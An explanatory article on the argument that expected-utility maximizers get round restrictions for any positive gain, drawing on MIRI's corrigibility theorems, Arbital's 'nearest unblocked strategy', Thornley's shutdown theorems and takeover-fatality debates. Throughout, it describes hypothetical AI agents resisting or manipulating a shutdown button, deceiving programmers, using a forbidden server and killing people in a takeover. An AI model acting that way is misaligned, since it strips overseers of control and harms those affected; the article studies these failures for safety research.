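# The argument that expected-utility maximizers exploit any positive gain from defeating a restriction

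## What does the argument claim?

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the best average outcome, by its own scoring of outcomes. People in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence, warn that such an agent will get around a restriction whenever doing so scores even slightly higher than obeying. This applies even if its designers thought the conflict between the agent's goal and their rule was too small to matter.

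The best-known statements of the argument come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, and from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many articles on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want). MIRI's researchers have also proved theorems about agents with an off-switch, but the argument itself uses simpler logic from decision theory.

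### Expected utility and the choice rule

Decision theorists use expected utility to rank options when nobody can be sure what an option will lead to. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, which records how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula

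EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given act A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

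Utilities do more than rank outcomes. If 4, 2 and 8 replace 5, 0 and 10, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The unit and the zero point, however, are arbitrary. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Corrigibility* (2015), MIRI's main paper on the subject, that multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant, does not change any preference between gambles. A difference in expected utility is therefore small only relative to a chosen scale. A gap of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes a gap of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the agent behaves identically.

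A maximizer takes the available option with the highest expected utility, no matter how small its lead over the others. Mathematicians write this rule as "arg-max", short for the argument (here, the option) at which a function reaches its maximum. If two options tie for the highest expected utility, the maximizer can take either.

Philosophers mostly discuss expected utility as a theory of how people ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals (2022), it is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though attitudes to risk and goods that resist comparison, among other things, have led some philosophers to alternatives. The theory is also used to describe how people actually choose, but it often fails at that. The safety argument uses the same mathematics to specify a machine. Its premise is that an agent always chooses an action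 with the highest expected utility, and its conclusions are about what such an agent would do.

The usual contrast to an expected-utility maximizer is a satisficer, an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. A satisficer looks for an option that meets an "aspiration level" rather than optimizing (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). Simon came to think it more realistic to set a separate level for each attribute, such as a house's price and floor size. Writers on AI usually set a single threshold on expected utility instead. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, for example, the agent may carry out any plan whose expected utility reaches 0.95.

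### A migration that must finish by morning

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the routine job of moving a database to new storage by morning. The operators tell the agent not to use one server, which is reserved for other teams. The agent's utility is 1 if the migration finishes in time and 0 if it does not, so the expected utility of a plan equals the probability that the plan will finish the migration in time.

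If the agent complies, that probability is 0.990. Using the reserved server's spare capacity would raise it to 0.996 if nobody interfered, but the risk that an operator notices and stops the job lowers it to 0.991.

The operators' instruction is a restriction, meaning any rule, block, penalty or off-switch that designers add to limit what an agent does. Using the server anyway is a circumvention option, meaning an available action that defeats or sidesteps a restriction. The gain, written g, is the expected utility of the best circumvention option minus that of the best compliant option. Both are measured by the agent's own utility function, with all downsides included. Here g = 0.991 − 0.990 = 0.001, so breaking the rule makes about one more migration in a thousand succeed.

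The agent counts only the drawbacks that lower its expected utility. For example, it counts the chance that an operator stops the job, because that makes finishing less likely, but not the trouble other teams have when their server slows down.

| Situation | Best compliant option | Using the server | g | Maximizer takes | Satisficer (threshold 0.95) accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.001 | the server | either option |
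| Agent's own machine is failing | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.5 | the server | only the server |
| Agent has a better tool for its own machine | 0.992 | 0.991 | −0.001 | compliance | either option |

The gain is 500 times as large in the second row as in the first, but the maximizer makes the same choice. The third row is just as important, though summaries of the argument tend to leave it out. A maximizer does not value breaking rules for its own sake. It will comply for a margin of 0.001 as readily as it will defect for the same margin. The satisficer may do either on an ordinary night, since its rule permits the compliant plan but does not require it.

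### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. The agent takes the available option with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility function does not fully count what the restriction protects.
3. A circumvention option exists, and the agent finds it.
4. That option has a higher expected utility than every compliant option, net of cost and risk (g > 0).

Therefore the agent takes the circumvention option, whatever the size of g.

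Given premises 1, 3 and 4, the conclusion follows from the definition of arg-max. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a walk-through of the 2015 paper, stresses that even MIRI's formal results are straightforward consequences of maximizing and need no special facts about off-switches. It gives the example of a gambler who values only money and has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, worth $55 on average. The gambler accepts a change that reduces the larger prize to $90 but makes it likelier, raising the average to $70. An agent that accepts some loss to get past a restriction is making the same kind of trade.

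The conclusion follows without Premise 2, but the premise explains why a positive gain should worry anyone. If the agent's utility function counted everything the restriction protects, at its proper weight, then g > 0 would mean that breaking the rule really was better, as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. A positive gain is worrying when the function leaves some of those things out. Yudkowsky's example, from the 2016 Stanford talk that MIRI published as *AI Alignment*, is a robot with the job of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Its utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A person in the workshop cares about more than that, and the talk's slides put that person's utility at 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000 for a death, with "a whole lot more" left unlisted. While the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty,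 the omissions do no harm, because both functions favour a full cauldron. They matter once the robot has other options, such as pouring forever.

If programmers make the obvious repair and add the missing item to the utility function as a penalty, the optimum moves to the closest option the penalty doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness, find it planning to administer heroin, and subtract 100 units of utility for that. The AI then plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalize all known drugs, it sets out to invent a new one, and when they penalize drugging by machines, it plans to pay people to do the job. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the original.

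The migration agent might avoid a penalty in the same way. If its engineers penalize running jobs on the reserved server, it might submit the job to a shared scheduler that uses that server, and the penalty as written would not apply. Here g is measured by the amended utility function, which includes the penalty. A penalty that covered every route and outweighed every benefit would make g negative, so the dispute is over whether designers can write one. Premise 2 might also fail if the agent treats the instruction itself as evidence of what its designers want, and therefore of what it should value.

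Premise 3 depends on how many options there are and how well the agent searches them. Arbital contrasts the real world with tic-tac-toe, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and be certain that no other square plays almost the same role. Nobody can run that check over a company's network, let alone chemistry or human persuasion. That gives some reason to expect that ways around a restriction exist, but it does not show that an agent will find all of them. Anyone who doubts that even a superintelligent agent would pick up every small gain is questioning this premise.

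The word "slightly" in premise 4 matters because a maximizer acts on any gain in expected utility, however small. The cauldron robot keeps working even when its goal seems satisfied, because a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9 per cent chance. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* generalizes the point. If for every plan there is another that uses one more joule of energy and scores higher, a maximizer will use all the energy it can reach.

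The same article guards against careless uses of the premise. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco may be better than not getting there, but a traveller would not be expected to pay that when another seller asks $400. Likewise, circumventing a restriction has to be better than every compliant alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* applies the same standard to any tactic when a more productive one is available. Someone who predicts that an agent will disable its off-switch therefore needs to explain why no compliant plan does better.

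Several questions discussed later concern premise 4. MIRI's proofs derive a positive gain for agents with an off-switch, under stated conditions. Another question is the premise's threshold, meaning how small a gain can be and still decide the choice. Because of estimation error, the gain might exist only in the agent's calculations. Pessimism about untested actions could turn a positive gain negative. It also affects premise 1, because a pessimist ranks options by something other than a plain average.

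Premise 1 draws the widest range of challenges because it specifies the kind of agent the argument is about. As written, it does not fit satisficers, approximate maximizers or policies that choose partly at random. Gradient training, which produces present-day AI systems through many small adjustments, raises the premise in another form, because it might favour whatever scores highest even if the trained system never computes an arg-max. Whether advanced AI systems will behave like maximizers at all is also an empirical question.

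### What a maximizer would do, what AI will do, what designers should plan for

The four premises support a conditional claim about what a maximizer would do in a certain position. Arbital sets the same limit on claims about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to need the same means, such as energy or continued operation. It says these claims concern "a logical property of the larger design space of possible agents" and do not forecast what happens in any particular laboratory. The conditional claim gives no probability that anyone will build such an agent, and no survey of existing AI products could refute it.

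The claim that future AI systems will slip past their restrictions for small gains is a forecast, and it needs evidence that real systems will satisfy the argument's premises, especially the first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that they will in a comment on Arbital's article about unblocked strategies. He agreed that a system built to maximize something, with ad hoc penalties for the bad solutions, looks doomed, and for that reason he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He and the person who replied both accepted that a system satisfying the premises would behave as the argument claims, but they disagreed about the forecast, specifically about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space".

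The remaining claim is advice to designers, which a person can accept while doubting the forecast. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states it as a design rule that human operators and an advanced AI should never come into conflict. Under this rule, if an AI is not ready for the internet, designers should first ask how to build one that would do nothing there even if it got access, and only then disconnect it. The page compares this disconnection to the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which engineers build even though they do not intend the core to melt. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky extends the rule to every safety measure proposed for a sufficiently advanced AI.

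Soares and colleagues reason that an agent with a positive incentive to deceive its programmers will search for ways to do it that their penalties do not cover. Even if the programmers expect the search to fail, they have written a program that harms them if it succeeds, and they "should have instead built a system that did not run the search". For the migration agent, this would mean that revoking its access to the reserved server is a sensible precaution but a poor main plan. The main plan would have to be to build an agent with no incentive to use the server. The four premises do not settle whether designers should go to that trouble when they do not expect to be building a maximizer.

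## How did MIRI's researchers state and prove it?

The idea is older than MIRI's proofs. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, resist being switched off and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

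In a talk on the paper, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered how designers might stop a system from modifying itself. They could lock it out of its own machine code, but if modifying the code served its goals, he said, the system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". They could instead give it a sort of revulsion against changing itself. Omohundro expected such a system to build proxy agents to run the computations it could not, or to add a layer of software on top of its code and modify that. The gain in his example is large, because a system that learns faster performs better from then on, and he did not discuss tiny gains.

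Soares and colleagues take two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "perverse instantiation" meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. In a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves as its programmers wish until they can no longer correct it, then pursues its own goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". *Corrigibility*, which MIRI first circulated in 2014, formulated part of the problem mathematically.

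### Why a penalty for deception leaves the incentive in place

An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its designers. Soares and colleagues first explain why a maximizer would not be corrigible. Suppose an agent maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. If the programmers notice the mistake, they will replace U with U*, and a future in which the agent pursues U* scores badly by U. The agent therefore does better by U if the programmers keep believing that U and U* are the same.

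An agent penalized for deception still has this incentive, so it looks for methods that the penalty does not cover. For example, it might report only true facts, chosen so that the programmers draw the wrong conclusion.

The paper cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell to show that a search can find solutions nobody foresaw. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. One solution turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The experiment supports the paper's premise about unexpected solutions, but it is not an example of circumvention because the algorithm had no restriction to get around.

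Arbital calls the general pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", and its example is the happiness-seeking AI described earlier, which moves from heroin to cocaine. In each round, the programmers add a penalty, P_i, to the utility function, U_i, to exclude X_i, the best attainable option under U_i. The new function, U_{i+1}, seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and gains more options. The best attainable option is then X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i but avoids the penalty.

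A bigger penalty would not help. Even if the programmers subtracted a million units of utility for heroin, the AI would still turn to cocaine, because the penalty does not apply to cocaine.

Good behaviour between patches is also weak evidence of safety. Late in Arbital's story, the programmers penalize the AI for persuading people to take drugs, and it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. It then becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it discovers that it could alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates. Programmers who tested it while it was helping the landladies would have found nothing wrong.

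Arbital gives three preconditions for the pattern:

1. The AI chooses options by their consequences, or runs some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion.
2. The domain is so rich that the programmers cannot be sure they have described every similar option.
3. The AI has no exact definition of what the programmers value in that domain.

Chess meets the second condition but not the third. Nobody can list all the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers do not have to keep patching its goals endlessly. No such definition exists for human happiness. Arbital concludes that designers should confine an AI to strategies they have actively approved, instead of allowing everything they have not prohibited.

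None of this is a proof. As evidence from practice, Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people often switch to one that barely complies with the letter of the law. The article concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but the comparison does show that the pattern requires no exotic technology, only someone who wants the profit and does not share the law's purpose.

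### The shutdown model and Theorem 1

For their proofs, Soares and colleagues reduce correction to its crudest form, a shutdown button. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action, which may be to shut down.

The agent is a maximizer throughout. When it chooses its opening action, it takes into account how it will respond to a press.

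The programmers have two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is a first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that makes the agent shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and gives it a reason to build other agents only if they also shut down when the button is pressed. In all other respects the agent should maximize U_N.

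The simplest combination scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. Shutting down after a press has utility c, and any other response to a press scores less. Rescaling either function on its own would not change the preferences it encodes. But when a single function combines them, the agent's preferences depend on the size of c relative to U_N.

Suppose the agent has a default action and a manipulative one, such as deceiving the programmers, that makes a press less likely. If nobody presses the button, the default action is worth v and the manipulative action is worth v − χ, where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the cost of manipulation. The button stays unpressed with probability p after the default action and p + δ after the manipulative one. The expected utilities are

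default: p·v + (1 − p)·c

manipulation: (p + δ)·(v − χ) + (1 − p − δ)·c.

If the default is the best compliant option, subtracting its expected utility from that of manipulation gives the gain, g:

g = δ·(v − χ − c) − p·χ.

The term containing δ is what the agent expects to win by making normal operation more likely. The term p·χ is what it expects to pay for that. The gain is positive, and the agent resists shutdown, whenever

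c < v − χ − p·χ/δ.

That is Theorem 1. If shutdown is worth too little, an agent that can make a press less likely will pay to do so.

Suppose a default action is worth 100, and a manipulative action is worth 99 but raises the chance that the button is not pressed from 0.90 to 0.95. The threshold for c is 99 − 0.90 × 1/0.05 = 81. If the programmers set c at 80, the default has an expected utility of 98 and manipulation 98.05, so the agent manipulates them for a gain of 0.05. If they set c at 82, the expected utilities are 98.2 and 98.15, so the agent takes the default action.

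Raising c by a large amount does not solve the problem. By Theorem 2, the mirror image of Theorem 1, an agent will accept a loss to bring about its own shutdown if shutdown is worth too much. If it cannot reach the button, it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. The table adds an action that carries the same loss as the deception but raises the chance of a press from 0.10 to 0.15.

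| Cost of manipulation (χ) | Agent prevents a press if c is below | Agent causes a press if c is above | Width of the safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 117 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 98.1 | 101.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.81 | 100.17 | 0.36 |

Setting c at exactly 100, the most the agent can get without a press, is safe in every row. The paper recommends this choice and adds in a footnote that a nearby value may work if manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but that the value must be closer if manipulation loses it less. In this example, if the agent loses a tenth as much utility, the programmers' margin for error is also a tenth as large. More capable agents can presumably find ways to deceive people that lose them less utility, so a value of c that was safe for one version of a system may not be safe for the next.

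Theorem 1 proves the positive gain that the general argument assumes, but only if a suitable manipulative action exists. Soares and colleagues also point out that an action can fit their formula without being manipulative. For example, making its subagents corrigible may take an agent extra effort, but it also reassures the programmers and so makes them less likely to press the shutdown button.

### Utility indifference, Theorem 4 and Theorem 6

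A fixed value of c soon goes wrong. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than shutdown, and it has a reason to protect itself from the button. After a heavy loss it has a reason to get the button pressed. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised a technique called utility indifference to keep the two cases in balance. In the version the paper examines, the agent's score after a press is U_S plus a correction, f, that depends on its opening action, a:

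f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The U_N term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the U_S term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It will still shut down after a press, because f does not depend on its final action and so cannot change which final action is best.

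The expected utility of any opening action is therefore E[U_N | no press; a], its value if nobody presses the button. By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever of two opening actions has the higher value in that case. In the earlier example, the default scores 100 and manipulation scores 99, however much the manipulation changes the chance of a press. The agent will not accept any loss, "no matter how small", to change that chance. A maximizer's sensitivity to small differences helps the designers here, because the agent would reject manipulation even if it lowered the score by only 0.001.

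The same sensitivity makes the technique fail when the agent builds something. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. It can include code that stops the machinery safely when someone presses the button, but the software then takes slightly longer to write. Suppose U_N assigns the project 100 with the code and 100.001 without it. After a press, U_S assigns 0 if the machinery stops safely and −1,000 if it keeps running.

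With the code, the correction f is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent's score after a press is 0 + 100 = 100. Without it, f is 100.001 + 1,000 = 1,100.001, and the score is −1,000 + 1,100.001 = 100.001. Because f cancels the whole penalty, the agent scores 0.001 higher without the code and leaves it out. By Theorem 6, if one action is better by U_N and another is better by U_S, the agent takes the first, no matter how small its advantage by U_N or how large the loss by U_S. The agent would therefore give up its ability to shut down for any gain in U_N.

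Theorem 6 applies to this one constructed utility function, not to all maximizers. Without the correction, an agent that expected the button to be pressed with probability 0.1 would expect to lose 100 by leaving the code out, so it would not do so to gain 0.001. The theorem still illustrates the general argument. Once the correction cancels the value of what the restriction protects, the agent chooses based on the tiny difference that remains.

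Utility indifference also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news", because before any press it acts as if nobody will press the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its expected utility is 10, because the coin has landed heads in every case where the button stays unpressed. In a more serious case, the agent might commit itself to acting destructively after any disappointing outcome, so that its programmers shut it down.

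Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the refund, which is central to the balancing technique. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but an agent using it acts as if it had false beliefs and can take bad gambles. The paper leaves the shutdown problem open and suggests that a solution may require abandoning utility maximization. Its results rule out particular designs but do not prove that a corrigible maximizer is impossible.

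### Thornley's theorems

MIRI's proofs assume that agents maximize expected utility. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote *The shutdown problem* (2024), obtained similar results from weaker assumptions. His agents have preferences between "lotteries" (sets of possible futures with probabilities attached) but need not have a utility function.

In his First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. If it prefers staying in operation to shutdown, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers shutdown, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof requires six conditions. The agent

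- ranks two lotteries the same way whatever else is on offer;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- does not care about the act of tampering in itself;
- does not mind a shift of probability between prospects it ranks equally;
- prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

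Tampering has no downside in this setting, so the agent will do it however weak its preference and however small the effect. Lowering the chance of a button press from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent is enough.

The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent would usually have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts during either a short or a long period before shutdown, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the periods are the same length. If it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either period, there are 36 ways to pair a short future with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short future and at most one long future, so it is indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the futures,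 and tampering with the button can make that future more likely.

Tampering usually takes time, computing power or other resources, and the Third Theorem covers such cases. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between immediate shutdown and one more step without discoveries. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, and an agent without patience would be of little use.

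Developers could try to break one of the First Theorem's conditions by training the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that this would give them real assurance. An agent trained not to block a person's way to the button might learn to avoid only that, and still build a decoy button, make threats or create copies of itself that ignore the button. The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem therefore applies to learned aversions as well as written penalties.

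The aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent finds an unprecedented opportunity. This worry applies only to large gains, because small ones will not overcome a general aversion to tampering. Thornley's Third Theorem therefore implies that some patient agents will make substantial sacrifices to get past a restriction, not that every small advantage defeats one.

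Thornley has explored dropping the assumption of complete preferences. The LessWrong post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives an informal reason why this might help. A useful agent will spend resources to move from a poor outcome to a good one while the button is unpressed. A neutral agent will not spend resources to exchange either outcome for a given outcome in which someone has pressed the button. An expected-utility maximizer cannot behave like this, because the pressed outcome would need the same utility as both the poor outcome and the good one. An agent with incomplete preferences can, because it need not rank the pressed outcome against the other two.

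The same post describes a remaining danger, that the agent might cause a press in some of the poor cases and prevent one in some others. This would get it more good outcomes without changing the overall chance of a press, but the programmers would still have lost control of the button. Thornley replied that under his proposal an agent would already prefer not to resist shutdown, because resistance uses up resources. This depends on developers managing to train the preferences he describes.

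### MIRI's restatement in 2025

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the 2015 paper without the theorems. MIRI's writers report that they held workshops for mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody produced a really good solution. They acknowledge that the problem has received far less effort than string theory, so their failure is only weak evidence that no solution exists.

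A footnote on the page says that real AI systems will not have utility functions that programmers can set as they like. The writers compare the model to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, and argue that anyone who cannot solve the simple case will have more trouble with a realistic one. The comparison works only if the realistic case keeps the feature that makes the simple one hard, which is that the agent compares every option on a single scale.

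Another page, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, argues more broadly that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles. MIRI's writers expect an AI that thinks this way to also get around its programmers' guardrails "whenever those guardrails make it harder to achieve some objective". They call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason, and expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will damage one quality or the other.

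The word "whenever" sets no minimum gain, so this is close to the original argument, but it applies to intelligence in general rather than to a defined choice rule. The theorems show what follows if an agent maximizes a given function, so they do not prove the wider claim that skill at solving problems requires treating every rule as an obstacle.

Readers on LessWrong raised a related objection in 2025 when a member reposted the material as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. One commenter thought that assuming expected-utility maximization in the toy model made the problem somewhere between hard to reason about and unsolvable. Another defended expected-utility theory as the best available model of rational agents. In a further reply, a commenter pointed out that people routinely depart from the theory, and recommended "a large serving of salt" with any prediction that people would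 break strongly held principles for a tiny gain.

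## How small can a gain be and still decide the choice?

The argument applies to any positive gain, however small. Someone who accepts that an agent is a perfect maximizer can still ask what makes a gain small, and whether something else in the agent's utility function might outweigh it.

### What "small" means to a maximizer

The unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary, so we can multiply all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing its preferences. Multiplying scales the gain by the same number, and adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Rescaling can therefore make a positive gain arbitrarily large or small, but it cannot change the gain's sign, and only the sign determines which option maximizes expected utility.

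Rescaling also leaves the ratio between two utility differences unchanged. In the migration example, g is 0.001 and the difference between success and failure is 1, so the ratio is one to a thousand in any units. The agent would therefore accept up to one extra chance in a thousand of failing, from some unrelated cause, to be able to use the reserved server. Designers who call the conflict small may be referring to this ratio or to the trouble for other teams, which the agent's utility function leaves out, but the arg-max rule doesn't depend on either.

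The size of a gain affects how easily designers can reverse the choice. Suppose the migration fails whenever an operator notices the agent on the reserved server. The example's figures then imply that operators notice about 0.5 per cent of the time. If they noticed slightly more than 0.6 per cent of the time, the gain would disappear and the agent would comply. On the night when the agent's own machine is failing, they would have to notice about half the time for the agent to comply.

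### A small weight on the other side

A maximizer's sensitivity to tiny differences can also favour the restriction. Suppose the migration agent also values compliance at 0.002. Obeying the operators is now worth 0.990 + 0.002 = 0.992, and using the server is still worth 0.991, so the agent obeys as reliably as it disobeyed before.

An agent obeys whenever the weight w it gives to compliance is larger than the gain it would otherwise get from circumvention. The claim that any positive gain is enough therefore holds only for an agent that gives compliance no weight. MIRI's Theorem 6 describes such an agent, because its correction term cancels everything the off-switch protects.

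The weight also has to apply to every way of breaking the rule, because a penalty on only the known methods would leave the agent free to use others, as in the heroin and cocaine example.

### The largest gain over many options

A defender of the argument can reply that a fixed weight has to exceed the largest gain the agent ever finds, not the typical one. Suppose the agent's own machine fails on one night in a thousand, when the reserved server offers a gain of 0.5. A weight of 0.002 is large enough on ordinary nights but not on that one. The chance of at least one such night is 63 per cent over 1,000 migrations and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. Operators who had watched the agent comply for a year might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the weight was large enough. Thornley similarly worries that a learned aversion to tampering might be too weak to outweigh an unprecedented opportunity.

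Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Not everyone will pick up $20 lying in the street, but somebody will try to take a billion dollars if a market anomaly makes it free.

The number of options also matters within a single task, although a wider search finds better compliant plans too. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans whose expected utilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and half of the plans comply. On average, the best compliant plan is only about 0.0001 worse than the best plan overall, so a weight of 0.002 would usually be enough to make the agent comply. The reply is stronger when a few plans are far better than all the others and the restriction blocks exactly those. A rule against acquiring more money or computing power may well do this.

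The gain also has an upper limit if the agent's utility does. The migration agent cannot do better than certain success, so on an ordinary night it can gain at most 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 from any circumvention option. A weight above 1 would deter it from deliberately using the server on any night. An agent that always wants more of something has no such limit, so any fixed weight might eventually be too small.

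### Would slight concern for humans be enough?

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would leave Earth its sunlight. He is answering people who expect it to because the solar system is so big that the AI would not need Earth's resources. He imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a Dyson shell, a structure that captures a star's whole output. Leaving a hole for Earth's light would reduce the energy the AI captures by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has reason to expect $77 from Arnault just because he would not miss it. Whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends far more on whether he wants to than on the size of his fortune.

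Nate Soares argued for a similar conclusion in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI indifferent to life can take both the Sun's energy and the much smaller amount in living things. It will consume Earth's plants and animals if they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival, which gives the first one another reason to get rid of them.

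In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano accepted that an indifferent AI might kill people for resources but thought other causes of death more likely. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the gain would come from avoiding the delay needed to keep Earth habitable, which would probably be nearer a month than a year. With a gain that small, he argued, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, with many possible sources of slight concern for the civilization that built it.

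Christiano argues that a very small concern for people can outweigh a very small gain from killing them. If the AI gains a billionth by killing people, a concern for them worth two billionths is enough to stop it. But a slight preference for harming people would also decide the choice, as he acknowledges with the words "one way or the other". He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions, most likely because AI systems at war with one another would need to grow fast or seize people's resources.

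Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but said it might then build an optimized imitation of them. He and Yudkowsky expanded on this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online resources for their 2025 book. An AI that slightly valued "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They argue that people will flourish only if the AI's most preferred achievable outcome includes flourishing people.

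Soares and Yudkowsky's strongest point is that if sparing people takes few resources, the AI needs to care less in order to do it, but it is no more likely to care about living people as they are. Christiano's strongest point is that Soares and Yudkowsky need to be confident about the preferences of minds nobody has seen, since a single weak preference of the right kind would make their prediction wrong.

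Readers on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, debated the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he chooses, not to whoever asks. Another reader thought a better comparison was someone whose company earned $77 a year before Arnault took it over, and who asks him to keep paying that amount as a pension. A commenter also warned that caring a little may not be enough, since an AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival would let that person die if air and food cost more.

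*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, attaches rough probabilities to these possibilities. Redwood estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. It gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep them alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. For example, the AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be in an industrial race with other AIs, or never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organizations. Together these guesses give about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough to protect most people from the AI's industrial expansion. Redwood still expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, partly because a small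 motivation would do little to stop an AI from killing people to win.

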